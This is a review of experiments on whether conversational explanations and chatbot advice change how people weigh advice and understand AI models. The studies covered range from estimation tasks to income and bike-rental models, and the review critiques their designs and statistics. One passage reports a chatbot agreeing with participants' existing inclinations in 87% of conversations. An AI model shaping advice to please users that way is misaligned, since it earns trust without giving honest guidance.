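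Suppose a student estimates how many football pitches would hold everyone in Germany. She first says 2,000, ChatGPT suggests 6,000, and she settles on 3,000. Her weight of advice is (3,000 − 2,000) ÷ (6,000 − 2,000) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she had started at 5,900 and finished at 6,500, her weight would have been 6. Researchers usually exclude extreme values for this reason.

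Back and colleagues also called their 53% and 48% figures a weight of advice, but they had no first estimate to subtract, so they counted participants who would have bought the recommended asset anyway as having followed the advice.

Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024), in *Conversational User Interfaces*, used the standard measure to separate the effect of an explanation from that of interactivity. They gave 472 university students ten estimation problems, including the football-pitch question. They had generated all the advice in advance with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They independently varied whether students received an explanation and whether students could interact with the adviser, which produced four groups.

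Explanations and interactivity each increased the weight that students gave to the advice. This is the most direct evidence that the two can work separately, and that some of the influence of a dialogic explanation may come from being able to interact, regardless of the explanation's content.

However, the interactivity was very limited. Students could press a button for more information but could not type their own questions. Back and colleagues had used a button as their example of an adviser that does not converse. The students' results support the claim that people take more from advice when they can request more information about it, which is more limited than having a conversation.

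Not every study has found an effect of explanations. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects with advice from a GPT model. A written justification did not significantly change how much weight they gave the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for moral questions. The results may differ because a justification matters more for an estimate, where a student can check the calculation, than for a factual question whose answer the student either knows or doesn't. Zhang's sample was also much smaller than that of Rebholz and colleagues.

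Zhang also found no significant difference between the weight students gave to correct advice and the weight they gave to incorrect advice. If this holds more widely, an interface that leads people to give advice more weight will usually lead them to give wrong advice more weight too.

### When following advice more closely helps

Whether a user gains from giving advice more weight depends on the quality of the advice and of her own first estimate. If an error is the estimate minus the right answer, and *w* is the weight of advice, then:

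**Final error** = (1 − *w*) × error of the first estimate + *w* × error of the advice

The table shows this for the student who began at 2,000 and was advised 6,000. With a weight of 0.25, she finishes at 3,000, and with a weight of 0.75, at 5,000.

| Right answer | First estimate off by | Final estimate off by, weight 0.25 | Final estimate off by, weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
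| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

If the right answer is 6,000, her estimate improves the more she follows the advice. If it is 2,000, any move toward the advice makes her estimate worse. If it is 3,000, the advice is worse than her own estimate, but moving slightly toward it still helps because her guess was too low and ChatGPT's was too high. The rule that people should follow advice only when it beats their own judgement is therefore slightly too strict for numerical estimates. But an interface that raised the weight she gives the advice from 0.25 to 0.75 would help her only where the advice was clearly better than her first estimate.

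Choices between two options leave no room for such compromises. A cautious client must either accept or refuse an aggressive portfolio. If her own judgement was to refuse, becoming more willing to accept moves her towards over-reliance. In decisions like this, greater uptake of advice is a benefit only when the adviser's judgement is better than the client's.

Because the researchers assigned the interface at random, these experiments can show that it changes how much people follow advice. Showing that people are better off also requires checking the outcome. In the Munich game, the advice was the best available by design and the researchers counted the points, so the finding that Charles brought no gain over a button is informative about whether people were better off. For the increase in the weight given to advice that Rebholz and colleagues found, we can't tell whether it is good or bad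 without knowing how accurate GPT-3.5 was on those ten problems and how accurate the students were without it.

### Tests with newer chatbots

Several recent experiments have examined the same questions with large language models, which can answer almost anything the user types. None exactly repeats the comparison between a form and a chat.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a large effect on trust and none on behaviour. They gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

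Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and more convincing by about the same amount. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a difference of a few pounds, so it is only weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect compared with no advice.

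The chatbot seems to have adapted to the people it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It also endorsed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Advice that mostly agrees with the user can earn her trust without changing her decision. Hildebrand and Bergner's clients received a recommendation that contradicted their own answers, so trusting it could change what they decided. There is no correct amount to give to charity, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected a mistake.

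In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people acted as investors with set preferences and discussed companies one at a time with a language model. They then rated the companies, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with that of a financial expert who knew the preferences. In one part of the study, participants talked to two advisers, one instructed to be extroverted and agreeable and the other to be conscientious and reserved.

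Participants preferred the extroverted adviser and felt more emotional trust in it. Emoticons and "Great, thanks!" had a similar effect in the older chatbots, but here the warmer adviser also gave worse advice. The sample was small, and participants were working from preferences that were not their own, which may have made them less alert to poor advice. Both advisers were conversational, so Takayanagi and colleagues' study provides evidence about an adviser's manner but not about how conversation compares with a static page.

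Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, came closest to isolating the effect of conversation. In the first of three experiments, investors read the earnings announcements of two companies and answered questions about them. One group typed questions to "FinGPT", a fictional tool that ran on ChatGPT, and watched the replies appear word by word. A second group saw the same questions and replies as a finished page, and a third worked without the tool.

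Investors who had typed the questions rated their unaided ability to process financial information higher than the other two groups rated theirs. But they scored lower on a quiz about the material than investors who had read the static page. Croom argues that interaction makes it harder for people to separate the tool's abilities from their own, so they credit themselves with what the tool can do. The lower scores could have a simpler cause, such as the distraction of typing and waiting, but distraction would not obviously explain the higher self-ratings.

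FinGPT gave information but did not recommend shares, so the experiment does not measure whether investors accept advice. It does suggest that conversation could affect investment in another way, by raising investors' view of their own ability. In Croom's third experiment, interactivity again raised this view, but only when the task was complex, and investors who rated their ability more highly were more willing to invest.

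## A human expert answering questions about an image classifier

Croom's investors learned less from typing questions than from reading the finished answers. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) reported a clear gain from conversation, but compared it with a weaker alternative. All 120 participants received a one-shot explanation of an image classifier, a model that assigns a photo to a category such as "Siamese cat". Half then questioned an expert about the explanation, and the other half reread it alone. The study appeared as a preprint in September 2023 and in a journal in May 2025.

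Participants in the conversation group thought software was answering them, but a human expert in machine learning typed the replies. Researchers use this method, called a Wizard-of-Oz study, to find out how people would respond to a system before anyone has built it.

### The explanations and the test

Each participant saw explanations from one of two feature attribution methods, Grad-CAM or LIME. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal calculations to estimate how strongly each area of the photo contributed to the predicted category, and shows the result as a heatmap over the photo, with the most influential areas in red. LIME works without access to the network's internals. It alters parts of the photo many times, records how the prediction changes, fits a simple linear model to the results and outlines the parts that mattered most. Short texts on the same page described the classifier, the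 method and the picture.

To test objective understanding, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to choose the best of three classifiers, so a guess would be right one time in three. The classifiers' accuracy on a standard set of photos was 84%, 72% and 57%, but participants did not see these figures. All three classifiers gave the same answer for each of five photos, so participants had only the explanations to judge which one would do best on new photos. In one example, the best classifier relied on both the head and the body of a Siamese cat, while a weaker one also relied on the background. A classifier that uses several parts of the animal can still recognise it when one part is hidden.

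Participants also answered 13 questions on a seven-point scale. One was about how well they understood the explanations, four were about trust, and eight were about acceptance. Acceptance here means how useful and easy to use people found the explanations and whether they intended to use them in future. These participants, unlike Robex's clients, were not given advice that they could accept.

The conversations were about a photo that did not appear in the test. They lasted 15 minutes on average, so the researchers gave the other group 15 minutes to reread. Everyone then repeated the same test and questions.

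| Measure (before → after) | Grad-CAM, expert | Grad-CAM, rereading | LIME, expert | LIME, rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of model | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
| Self-rated understanding | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 5.49 → 6.12 | 5.58 → 5.46 | 5.09 → 5.92 | 5.67 → 5.33 |
| Ease of use | 4.71 → 5.58 | 4.36 → 4.70 | 4.48 → 5.28 | 4.87 → 4.48 |
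| Intention to use | 5.52 → 6.08 | 5.45 → 5.33 | 5.25 → 5.83 | 5.73 → 5.27 |
| Trust | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.22 → 4.42 | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.37 → 4.36 |

### How large the gains were

Every score in the conversation group rose significantly. With either method, the group's score for choosing a model rose 12 percentage points more than the rereading group's. On a test of five photos, that is a little over half an extra correct answer per person, a modest gain for 15 minutes with an expert.

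Self-rated understanding rose by about 1.3 points with both methods, but it was a poor guide to test performance. Before the conversation, people with Grad-CAM chose correctly more than twice as often as people with LIME, but both groups rated their understanding almost equally. Afterwards, the LIME group rated its understanding at 5.30 out of 7 and still chose the wrong classifier nearly half the time. Some of them probably thought they understood more than they did. People with Grad-CAM may have understood more than they thought, because a participant can see that a heatmap covers the cat and not the sofa without knowing how the method produced it.

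Rereading lowered people's ratings of the explanations' usefulness and their intention to use them, with both LIME and Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues state that ease of use also fell, but their figures show that it fell with LIME and rose with Grad-CAM. They suggest that people became frustrated trying to understand the material alone. Boredom is another possibility, since a timer kept the readers on the page for the full 15 minutes.

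The LIME readers had also started with higher ratings than the people who later talked to an expert, so part of the drop in their ratings could be a return towards the average. That can't explain all of it, because their final ratings were well below those of the conversation group.

### What participants asked

The 60 conversations contained 397 questions, which Zhang and colleagues sorted into six types:

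| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Basic ideas about explanation methods | 95 |
| How the explanation method works | 91 |
| Basic ideas in machine learning | 85 |
| Uses, accuracy and limits of the classifier | 68 |
| Requests for other explanations or comparisons | 42 |
| How to read the picture | 16 |

Most participants were students or staff from outside engineering, and many needed background that the page didn't explain. One asked what a deep neural network was. Others thought LIME was part of the classifier, but it is a separate program that examines the classifier from outside.

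Only 16 questions were about reading the picture. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the pictures were fairly easy to understand, but their own examples give reason to doubt it. Several participants thought that a Grad-CAM heatmap showed the animal's body heat, and one asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" People who believed this would see no need to ask what the colours meant. The expert could correct them only because their other questions revealed the mistake.

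A designer who had read these conversations could add a sentence to the page explaining that the colours show importance, not temperature. Designers can therefore also use conversations to find out what a one-shot explanation should include. But some questions would be hard to settle in a sentence. One participant asked how anyone could be sure that the explanation method followed the same logic as the classifier. This is the problem of faithfulness, and an expert would have to admit that the two don't always match.

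### Questions about hotels

People's questions depend on the decision they have to make. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Conversational review-based explanations for recommender systems*, ran a Wizard-of-Oz study of a website that recommended hotels based on guests' reviews. Twenty people ranked the aspects of a hotel that mattered most to them, received six recommendations and typed questions into a chat box. A researcher replied, following a fixed scheme. The study had no comparison group, so it provides evidence about what people ask but not about how the answers affect them.

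The instructions stressed that the chat box was there to explain the recommendations. Even so, participants most often asked for a fact about a single hotel, such as whether it had a pool (29 of 81 questions). In another 14 questions, they asked why the system had recommended a particular hotel. They asked almost nothing about the algorithm or its data, and nobody asked how accurate the recommendations were.

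Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler suggest that people had little reason to examine the system because the recommendations seemed reasonable and the stakes were low. The tasks also differed. The Nanyang participants had to judge classifiers from their explanations, so they had reason to ask how the explanations worked. Someone choosing a hotel mainly needs to know about the hotel, and a chatbot that could only report feature attributions could not tell them whether the hotel had a pool.

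None of the methods the researchers had planned for automatic answers could handle about 17% of the hotel questions. One participant asked whether a hotel had upgraded its internet service since some of the reviews were written. The researcher could give only an approximate answer based on guests' opinions, and the participant replied, "That doesn't answer my question". Hernandez-Bocanegra later built a working chatbot for such questions and describes it in her dissertation, *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*.

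### How people without training explain a prediction

The Nanyang experts knew the explanation methods well, but the explainers in *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026), a University of Gothenburg study, had no such expertise. Between 2022 and 2024, 74 volunteers rated short pieces of music, and a statistical model estimated their personality traits from the ratings. The volunteers then chatted in pairs, where one person saw the other's results, with charts of how each musical preference had contributed, and had to explain them. Thirteen of the 35 conversations dealt with the reasons for a prediction.

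Explainers usually named a preference that had affected the score, and some also cited a general rule. One told a listener that openness went with a taste for acoustic music, and then that the listener had shown this taste. The rule connects the evidence to the conclusion, but an attribution chart showing only this listener's scores would omit it. The Gothenburg model was simple enough for such rules to describe it accurately. A deep network may have no short, accurate rule, so a chatbot that also cited general rules could easily give a false one.

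Explainers also corrected false assumptions in the questions. A listener who asked, "Why am I neurotic?" learned that the score was below the midpoint. Another mentioned listening to a lot of heavy metal and asked whether loud, fast music had affected the score. The explainer replied that the ratings pointed to a preference for slower, quieter music. According to *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems*, an earlier review of 15 conversational explanation systems found none that could make such corrections.

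The explainers also made mistakes. One attributed a low neuroticism score to a listener's lukewarm opinion of death metal, although the model did not consider genres. Another misread the charts and told a listener that their low openness score came from not liking loud, high-energy music, when the model had inferred that they did like it. The listener objected that none of the pieces had seemed loud, then wrote "but ok, I see", and later said they still couldn't make sense of the score. Being able to ask again let this listener express doubt but didn't expose the error, because only the explainer could see the charts.

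### From an expert to a chatbot

The Nanyang study supports the conclusion that people learn more from 15 minutes of questioning an expert than from 15 minutes of rereading the same page alone. Zhang (2024) makes a broader claim in *User-Centered Dialogue Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describing it as proof that free-form conversation improves people's understanding of explanations. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two conditions differed in more than the chance to ask questions.

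The conversation group received information that the readers never saw, such as what a neural network is. It probably also paid more attention, since a person in a chat has to keep reading and replying, while a reader can look away until the timer runs out. A third group that read a list of common questions with the experts' answers would have shown how much of the gain came from the information. Croom's experiment included a group like this.

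The researchers gave each group the same amount of time, which was fair for the experiment. But in ordinary use, few people would study a one-shot explanation for 15 minutes, so a conversation of that length would take longer than reading the explanation.

The trust results are compatible with the findings about Robex. The four trust questions were about Grad-CAM or LIME, for instance whether people could depend on the method to explain predictions. None were about the classifier, and nobody had to decide whether to follow its advice. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose photos for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations. Higher trust may have been justified in these cases, but the researchers did not check whether it was. If participants had seen a misleading heatmap, a good expert would probably have warned them, but we can't assume that a chatbot would.

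### A language model trained to take the expert's place

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the expert with a language model. Their system, EMCEE, is based on LLaVA-1.5, a model that can process images as well as text. The 60 conversations with experts were too few to train it, so the researchers had the model write its own training material in a repeated cycle:

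1. The model writes 2,000 imaginary conversations about explanations.
2. A second program removes answers that it classifies as false, such as a claim that Grad-CAM has no limitations.
3. The researchers train the model on what remains and begin again with the improved version.

They ran five rounds. Models trained on their own writing tend to become repetitive, so EMCEE also has a penalty for reusing words. A language model gives every possible next word a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

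**Probability of a word** = exp(*z* ÷ *d*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z* ÷ *d*) over all words

The researchers set *d* to 1.2 for words not yet used in the round's conversations and 2.3 for words already used. Suppose two words both score 6. The new word gets a weight of exp(6/1.2), or about 148, and the used word gets exp(6/2.3), or about 14, so the model is roughly eleven times as likely to choose the new word.

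The program that removes false answers is a weaker part of the design. In a test on unseen sentences, it classified only 79.5% correctly, so some errors would have remained in the training material.

Zhang and colleagues then tested EMCEE on 60 new participants. The task was again to choose a classifier, but with two more explanation methods added. Twenty people talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 reread the material. Averaged over the four explanation methods, the share of correct choices rose by 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with LLaVA-1.5 and 2 with rereading.

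For the two methods that both studies used, EMCEE's results were remarkably close to the expert's.

| Measure (before → after) | Human expert | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of model, Grad-CAM | 82% → 92% | 80% → 92% |
| Correct choice of model, LIME | 38% → 53% | 36% → 52% |
| Self-rated understanding, Grad-CAM | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.00 → 5.40 |
| Self-rated understanding, LIME | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.20 → 5.20 |
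| Trust, Grad-CAM | 4.40 → 5.19 | 4.15 → 5.25 |
| Trust, LIME | 4.15 → 4.92 | 4.20 → 4.85 |

Each EMCEE figure in the table comes from five people, compared with 30 for each expert figure, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Five people taking a five-photo test give 25 answers, so the rise from 36% to 52% is four more correct answers. The two studies were also separate experiments, and no group in the second one talked to an expert. The results make it plausible that software can produce much of the expert's effect, but they can't show that the two are equally good.

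EMCEE's answers were less reliable than its users' ratings might suggest. Three annotators checked a sample of 30 and judged about one in six factually wrong, compared with a little over one in four for LLaVA-1.5. A newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes. Despite the errors, EMCEE's users ended up trusting the explanation methods about as much as people who had talked to an expert. They were asking about Grad-CAM because they didn't know how it worked, so they had little means of spotting a wrong answer.

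LLaVA-1.5 raised self-rated understanding by 0.8 points, more than half of EMCEE's 1.3, but improved model choice by well under half as much as EMCEE did. The groups were so small that this difference may be due to chance, but it would fit an illusion of explanatory depth.

In the 40 conversations with EMCEE and LLaVA-1.5, 103 of the 358 questions went beyond the explanation on the page. One participant asked how the classifier would handle a photo in which something blocked an important part of the animal. A reliable answer would require covering that part and running the classifier again, which EMCEE doesn't do.

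## Experiments that tested what users learned by asking questions

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned a human expert heard things that weren't on the page given to readers, so their gains may have come from the extra information. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) ruled this out by giving the people who couldn't ask questions a report with all the available explanations. The study also tested everyone before and after the explanations, to separate what people had learned from what they could already guess.

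### Predicting what an income model will say

The researchers, at Bielefeld University in Germany, trained a model to predict from details such as age, occupation and investments whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then recruited 200 people online, in April 2024 according to the published paper (the preprint gives April 2023), and tested how well these participants could predict the model's answers. The experiment had three phases:

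1. Participants read descriptions of ten people and judged their incomes, without any information about the model.
2. In the learning phase, they worked through ten altered versions of these people. For each one, they made a prediction and then saw the model's prediction with explanations. They then predicted the result for a further altered version, with the changes highlighted.
3. They saw the original ten people again and predicted how the model would classify them, without any help.

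The two groups differed only in how they received the explanations in the learning phase. One group clicked on questions in a menu, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group read a report with all the explanations, in the same order as the menu.

| Question on the menu | Content of the answer |
|---|---|
| Which attributes have the biggest impact on this prediction? | The top three, from feature attribution |
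| Which have the smallest impact? | The least important, from the same method |
| How strong is each attribute? | A chart of all the contributions |
| Which attributes would have to differ to switch the prediction? | Several counterfactual explanations |
| How much can change without switching it? | A set of conditions that keep the prediction the same |
| What happens if this one attribute changes? | The values of that attribute that would switch the prediction |
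| How are the values of this attribute distributed in the data? | The range and average, or a bar chart |

Users chose their questions from a menu and could not type their own, and software produced all the answers. Mindlin and colleagues used a menu partly because a system that could process typed questions would have needed about 40,000 example phrases for each new dataset. The menu also prevented the software from misinterpreting questions. However, it made the "dialogue" fairly close to an explanation dashboard, since users picked from a fixed set of explanations and the chat window mainly recorded their choices.

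A pilot study with 80 computer science students used a model that predicted diabetes. Some students found the medical terms so unfamiliar that they guessed or searched online. They also struggled to remember numerical thresholds, which changed from case to case. The researchers therefore switched to a model that predicted income, whose attributes are mostly everyday categories.

### Why participants first answered unaided

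The disadvantage of a familiar subject is that people can do well without learning anything. Someone who has never seen the model would still guess that a 50-year-old manager earns more than a 19-year-old cashier, and the model's prediction would usually be the same. A participant who gets eight out of ten right in the final test has probably learned something about the model if she started with five, but she may have learned nothing from the explanations if she started with eight.

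Random assignment should spread good guessers evenly between the groups, but with only about 50 people in each, one group can still end up with more of them by chance. Mindlin and colleagues used the first phase to check for this and found no significant difference between the groups' initial scores.

However, the first and last tests do not measure quite the same thing. The researchers scored the first against people's real incomes, while in the last, participants had to say what the model would predict. Subtracting one score from the other would give only a rough measure of learning, and the main comparison uses the final scores alone. The final test also repeated the ten opening cases, so it can't show whether participants could predict the model's output for people unlike those they had studied.

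*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) instead had participants predict a model's output in a task where neither prior knowledge nor visual intuition could help, and a guess would be right half the time. A group that scores reliably above 50% must therefore have learned something about the model. However, such a task is less like real advice, because loan applicants and insurance clients have prior beliefs, which a good explanation sometimes has to correct.

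The 2026 paper treats a good score on such a prediction test as a minimum requirement, since people who can predict what a model will do don't necessarily make better decisions with it. It also warns that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature.

### A moderate gain from choosing questions

Exclusions left 107 people, 54 who had read the report and 53 who had asked questions. Mindlin and colleagues scored them with a statistical model that accounts for some cases being harder than others. Those who had asked questions did better in the final test (p = 0.004).

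The paper gives no average scores or effect size, but its test statistic can be converted into one. The Mann-Whitney test compares every person in one group with every person in the other, which makes 53 × 54 = 2,862 pairs here. The statistic, U = 998, counts the pairs in which the report reader came out ahead, with a tie counting as half. So:

**Share of pairs in which the question-asker did better** = 1 − 998 ÷ 2,862 = 65%

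If asking questions made no difference, a randomly chosen question-asker would beat a randomly chosen report reader about 50% of the time. In the first test, the share was within two percentage points of that. The gain is moderate, since the report reader would still win about one time in three.

The p-value seems to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, so the result is statistically significant either way.

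The groups did not differ significantly in the short tests during the learning phase, in their confidence or in their perceived understanding. The short tests came straight after the explanations and used very similar cases, so people in both groups may have found it easy to apply what they had just seen. The difference appeared only when participants had to remember what they had learned. Perhaps people remember an answer better when they have chosen the question, but the experiment did not test memory separately.

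People who talked to the human expert rated their own understanding much higher afterwards, and some of them were probably overconfident. In the income experiment, however, the people who asked questions understood the model better than the report readers but did not rate their own understanding higher, so there is no sign that choosing questions contributed to an illusion of explanatory depth.

The report contained everything on the menu, so extra information can't explain the gain. But asking questions may not be the cause either, because the report readers received all the explanations at once, ten times over, and may have begun to skim. A third group given the same answers one at a time, in an order set by the researchers, would have shown whether shorter portions were enough to produce the gain.

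In the preprint, Mindlin and colleagues noted that report readers often kept their original predictions after the learning phase. Readers who did well on the first test also tended to do well on the last (r = 0.43), as one would expect if many were still relying on intuition.

### How the exclusions could affect the result

The researchers removed 93 of the 200 participants for failing attention checks, finishing implausibly fast or not finishing. The least straightforward check used a made-up attribute in the descriptions, "Work Life Balance", which had random values and no effect on the model's predictions. The researchers excluded anyone who cited it as a reason in the final test.

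Citing an irrelevant attribute can be a sign of inattention, but it is also a sign of not having learned how the model works. The check may also have affected the groups differently. Everyone who got a report was told that this attribute was the least important, while people with the menu would find out only if they asked a question that revealed it. If the check removed people who had asked very few questions, the remaining question-askers were more curious on average than the original group.

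The exclusions would also have removed readers who skimmed the report, so the overall bias could go either way. The paper does not break down the exclusions by group or by reason. The finding applies to people who engage with the explanations. An analysis of everyone who finished would better show the effect on ordinary users.

### Which questions went with learning more

Mindlin and colleagues compared how two groups of question-askers used the menu: the 15 with the highest final scores and the 15 with the lowest. The high scorers asked more questions. They most often asked what would happen if a single attribute changed, and next most often which attributes mattered most. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, then asked about changing individual ones. The low scorers more often went straight to asking about a changed attribute, and they stopped sooner.

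Across the whole group, people who asked more questions about individual attributes tended to score higher in the final test (r = 0.51), which corresponds to about 26% of the variation in scores. With only 53 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.7. The preprint reported no significant correlation of this kind, so the finding may depend on how the researchers grouped the questions.

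Participants who were more interested, or better at this sort of task, would probably have asked more questions and scored higher anyway, so these results do not show that making people ask more would teach them more. Still, asking what-if questions is good practice for predicting what a model will do. A user who learns that a large investment gain would move the model's prediction for someone above $50,000 can apply this to the next person with such a gain, whereas a list of the most important attributes does not tell her which values would change the prediction.

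High scorers asked what-if questions most often, but both high and low scorers rated the answers to them as the least useful. A designer who relied on user ratings might have removed these questions.

### Looking for errors in a bike-rental model

A participant who learned to predict the income model perfectly would also repeat its mistakes. Mindlin and colleagues did not distinguish between the model's right and wrong predictions, so their experiment does not show whether asking questions helps people notice an error. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues tested this directly in a preliminary experiment, published as *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* in May 2026.

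Their model used the weather, season, time and type of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. It added up a separate contribution from each feature, so a dashboard could show exactly how temperature, for example, affected the prediction. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 bikes to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

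The 42 participants had at least a year's work experience and made decisions in their jobs. They all saw the dashboard, with predictions and charts from the prediction model, and could use a panel beside it for further help. For one group, the panel contained an assistant, an OpenAI language model that could answer typed questions and call functions to get information from the prediction model. For the other, it contained fixed questions and answers on how to interpret the charts. The researchers based these on common questions from a pretest and on the topics they designed the assistant to cover.

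Participants first worked through 16 cases, eight that the model predicted well and eight that it predicted badly. They knew the model was imperfect, and after each of their own predictions, they saw how accurate they and the model had been. They then made predictions for new, comparable cases without feedback or the help panel. A bonus of up to £8 depended on their accuracy in this second part.

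Finally, participants answered two sets of eight multiple-choice questions. One set tested whether they knew how the model behaved, such as how a feature affected its predictions in a certain range. In the other, they had to pick the range of a feature in which the model made large errors. The researchers determined the right answers by comparing the model with a version trained on all the data.

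### No measurable advantage for the assistant

Kruschel and colleagues expected the conversational assistant to do better on all three measures. The results did not bear this out.

| Measure | Conversational assistant | Fixed questions and answers | Guessing, or the model alone | p-value for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding, share correct | 50% | 47% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Error identification, share correct | 34% | 31% | 17% | 0.55 |
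| Average prediction error, in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 | 0.64 |

Users of the assistant scored three percentage points higher on both understanding and error identification, or about a quarter of one question in each set of eight. Their predictions were very slightly worse.

The study was too small to rule out a useful difference. Based on the published figures, the true effect on understanding could be anywhere between about 9 percentage points in favour of the fixed answers and 15 in favour of the assistant. If the benefit of conversation were as large as the gain in the income experiment, a study of 42 people would detect it only about 40% of the time. Kruschel and colleagues argue that a much larger sample would probably not change the result, because the observed effect is so small. This gives too much weight to an estimate from 42 people, since the true effect could be well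 above the observed one.

Both groups predicted bike rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 bikes compared with its 121. They could have done this without knowing where the model went wrong. Suppose people rented 300 bikes, the model predicted 420, and a participant would have guessed 220. If she averages the two predictions, she answers 320 and is off by only 20, without knowing why the model's was too high.

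Participants' answers to the questions about errors suggest that they did miss most of the model's weaknesses. They answered about a third of the questions correctly, but would have got about a sixth right by guessing alone. If those who didn't know the answer guessed at random, participants knew it about one time in five. Their predictions were still better than the model's, which fits Kruschel and colleagues' suggestion that participants may have relied on common sense about cycling, or on rules of thumb picked up from the feedback.

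The experiment had no unaided first phase to measure that common sense and no group without a help panel, so it can't show whether either kind of help taught people anything beyond what they learned from the charts and the feedback.

### Why the two experiments may have come out differently

The designs differ in several ways that could account for the results.

| | Mindlin and colleagues | Kruschel and colleagues |
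|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 107 | 42 |
| Source of the answers | Software, for a menu of seven questions | A language model, for typed questions |
| Alternative | A report with all the explanations | A panel of fixed questions and answers |
| Information available | No more for the question-askers than for the readers | Probably more for the chat users |
| Wrong predictions | Not chosen deliberately | Half of the learning cases |
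| Users had to find errors | No | Yes |
| Number of questions asked | Higher among high scorers, no averages given | No figures, but "modest engagement" with the help |

The two experiments may have had different results mainly because of what they gave people who couldn't ask questions. In the income experiment, these people had to take in one long report. In the bike experiment, they could open a panel and look for the question that interested them, much as the successful group in the income experiment did with its menu. Both results are consistent with people learning more when they can choose which explanation to see, but not gaining much more from being able to type the question in their own words. Croom's result for investors who typed their questions also gives some reason to doubt that typing helps.

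Another explanation is that participants who had the chat panel rarely used it. Kruschel and colleagues describe engagement as modest, and suggest that the task may have been too simple to raise many questions or that the charts had already answered them. If most participants ignored the panel, the experiment mainly compared two groups viewing the same dashboard. In the income experiment, by contrast, question-askers could get explanations only through the menu.

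The tests also required different knowledge. To predict a model's output, a user has to know what the model does, which an explanation method can show. Finding an error also requires knowing what the model should have done, and the method has no information about this. A chart might show that the model predicts more rentals in strong wind, but the user has to realise that this makes no sense. An assistant that explains the chart clearly could even make the pattern seem reasonable. The loan chatbot's test of understanding, in which users name the three most important features, is closer to the income test, because a user can get full marks without noticing that the model is wrong.

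The quality of the chatbot may also matter. *SimXAI* (2026) describes a language layer added to TalkToModel, an earlier chatbot that answers questions about a prediction model. Over 30 sessions, users with the new layer did better on objective tasks than users of the original chatbot, and their chats averaged 5.8 minutes instead of 7.4. They also rated the chatbot higher for keeping track of the conversation (4.37 compared with 3.13). The study shows that a poor result for one chatbot need not apply to another. Because both versions were conversational, it did not test whether either was better than a static explanation.

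In the final tests, participants in the income experiment had no explanations, and those in the bike experiment no longer had the help panel. Removing this support was the right way to measure what people had learned. It is also relevant to empowerment, since a person who has to defend a decision later may not have the chatbot with her. But a client deciding on a loan or an insurance plan can usually keep asking questions until she decides. The assistant might have helped the bike-rental participants more if they had still had it when they made the predictions that earned them money.

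For their full study, Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group that gets no help and a model whose workings are not visible in charts. They also plan to use a more realistic share of wrong predictions, because an even split of right and wrong ones may have misled participants about how reliable the model was.

### A planned test of accepting and rejecting advice

Neither experiment measured appropriate reliance. Participants in the income experiment did not receive advice for a decision of their own, and those in the bike experiment saw the model's prediction before entering their own, so there is no way to tell how much it changed their minds.

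*Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance* (Lomo and Singh, 2025), a short paper presented at the International Conference on Information Systems, describes the design of an experiment in which people decide, with advice from an AI system, whether something is genuine or deceptive. The experiment compares static charts with explanations in a natural-language dialogue, and looks at trust, confidence and what people learn. Lomo and Singh expected dialogue to help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, but their abstract reports no results.

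They predicted that both measures of appropriate reliance, RAIR and RSR, would rise. That is a demanding prediction because the one-shot explanation that Schemmer and colleagues tested did not improve RSR.

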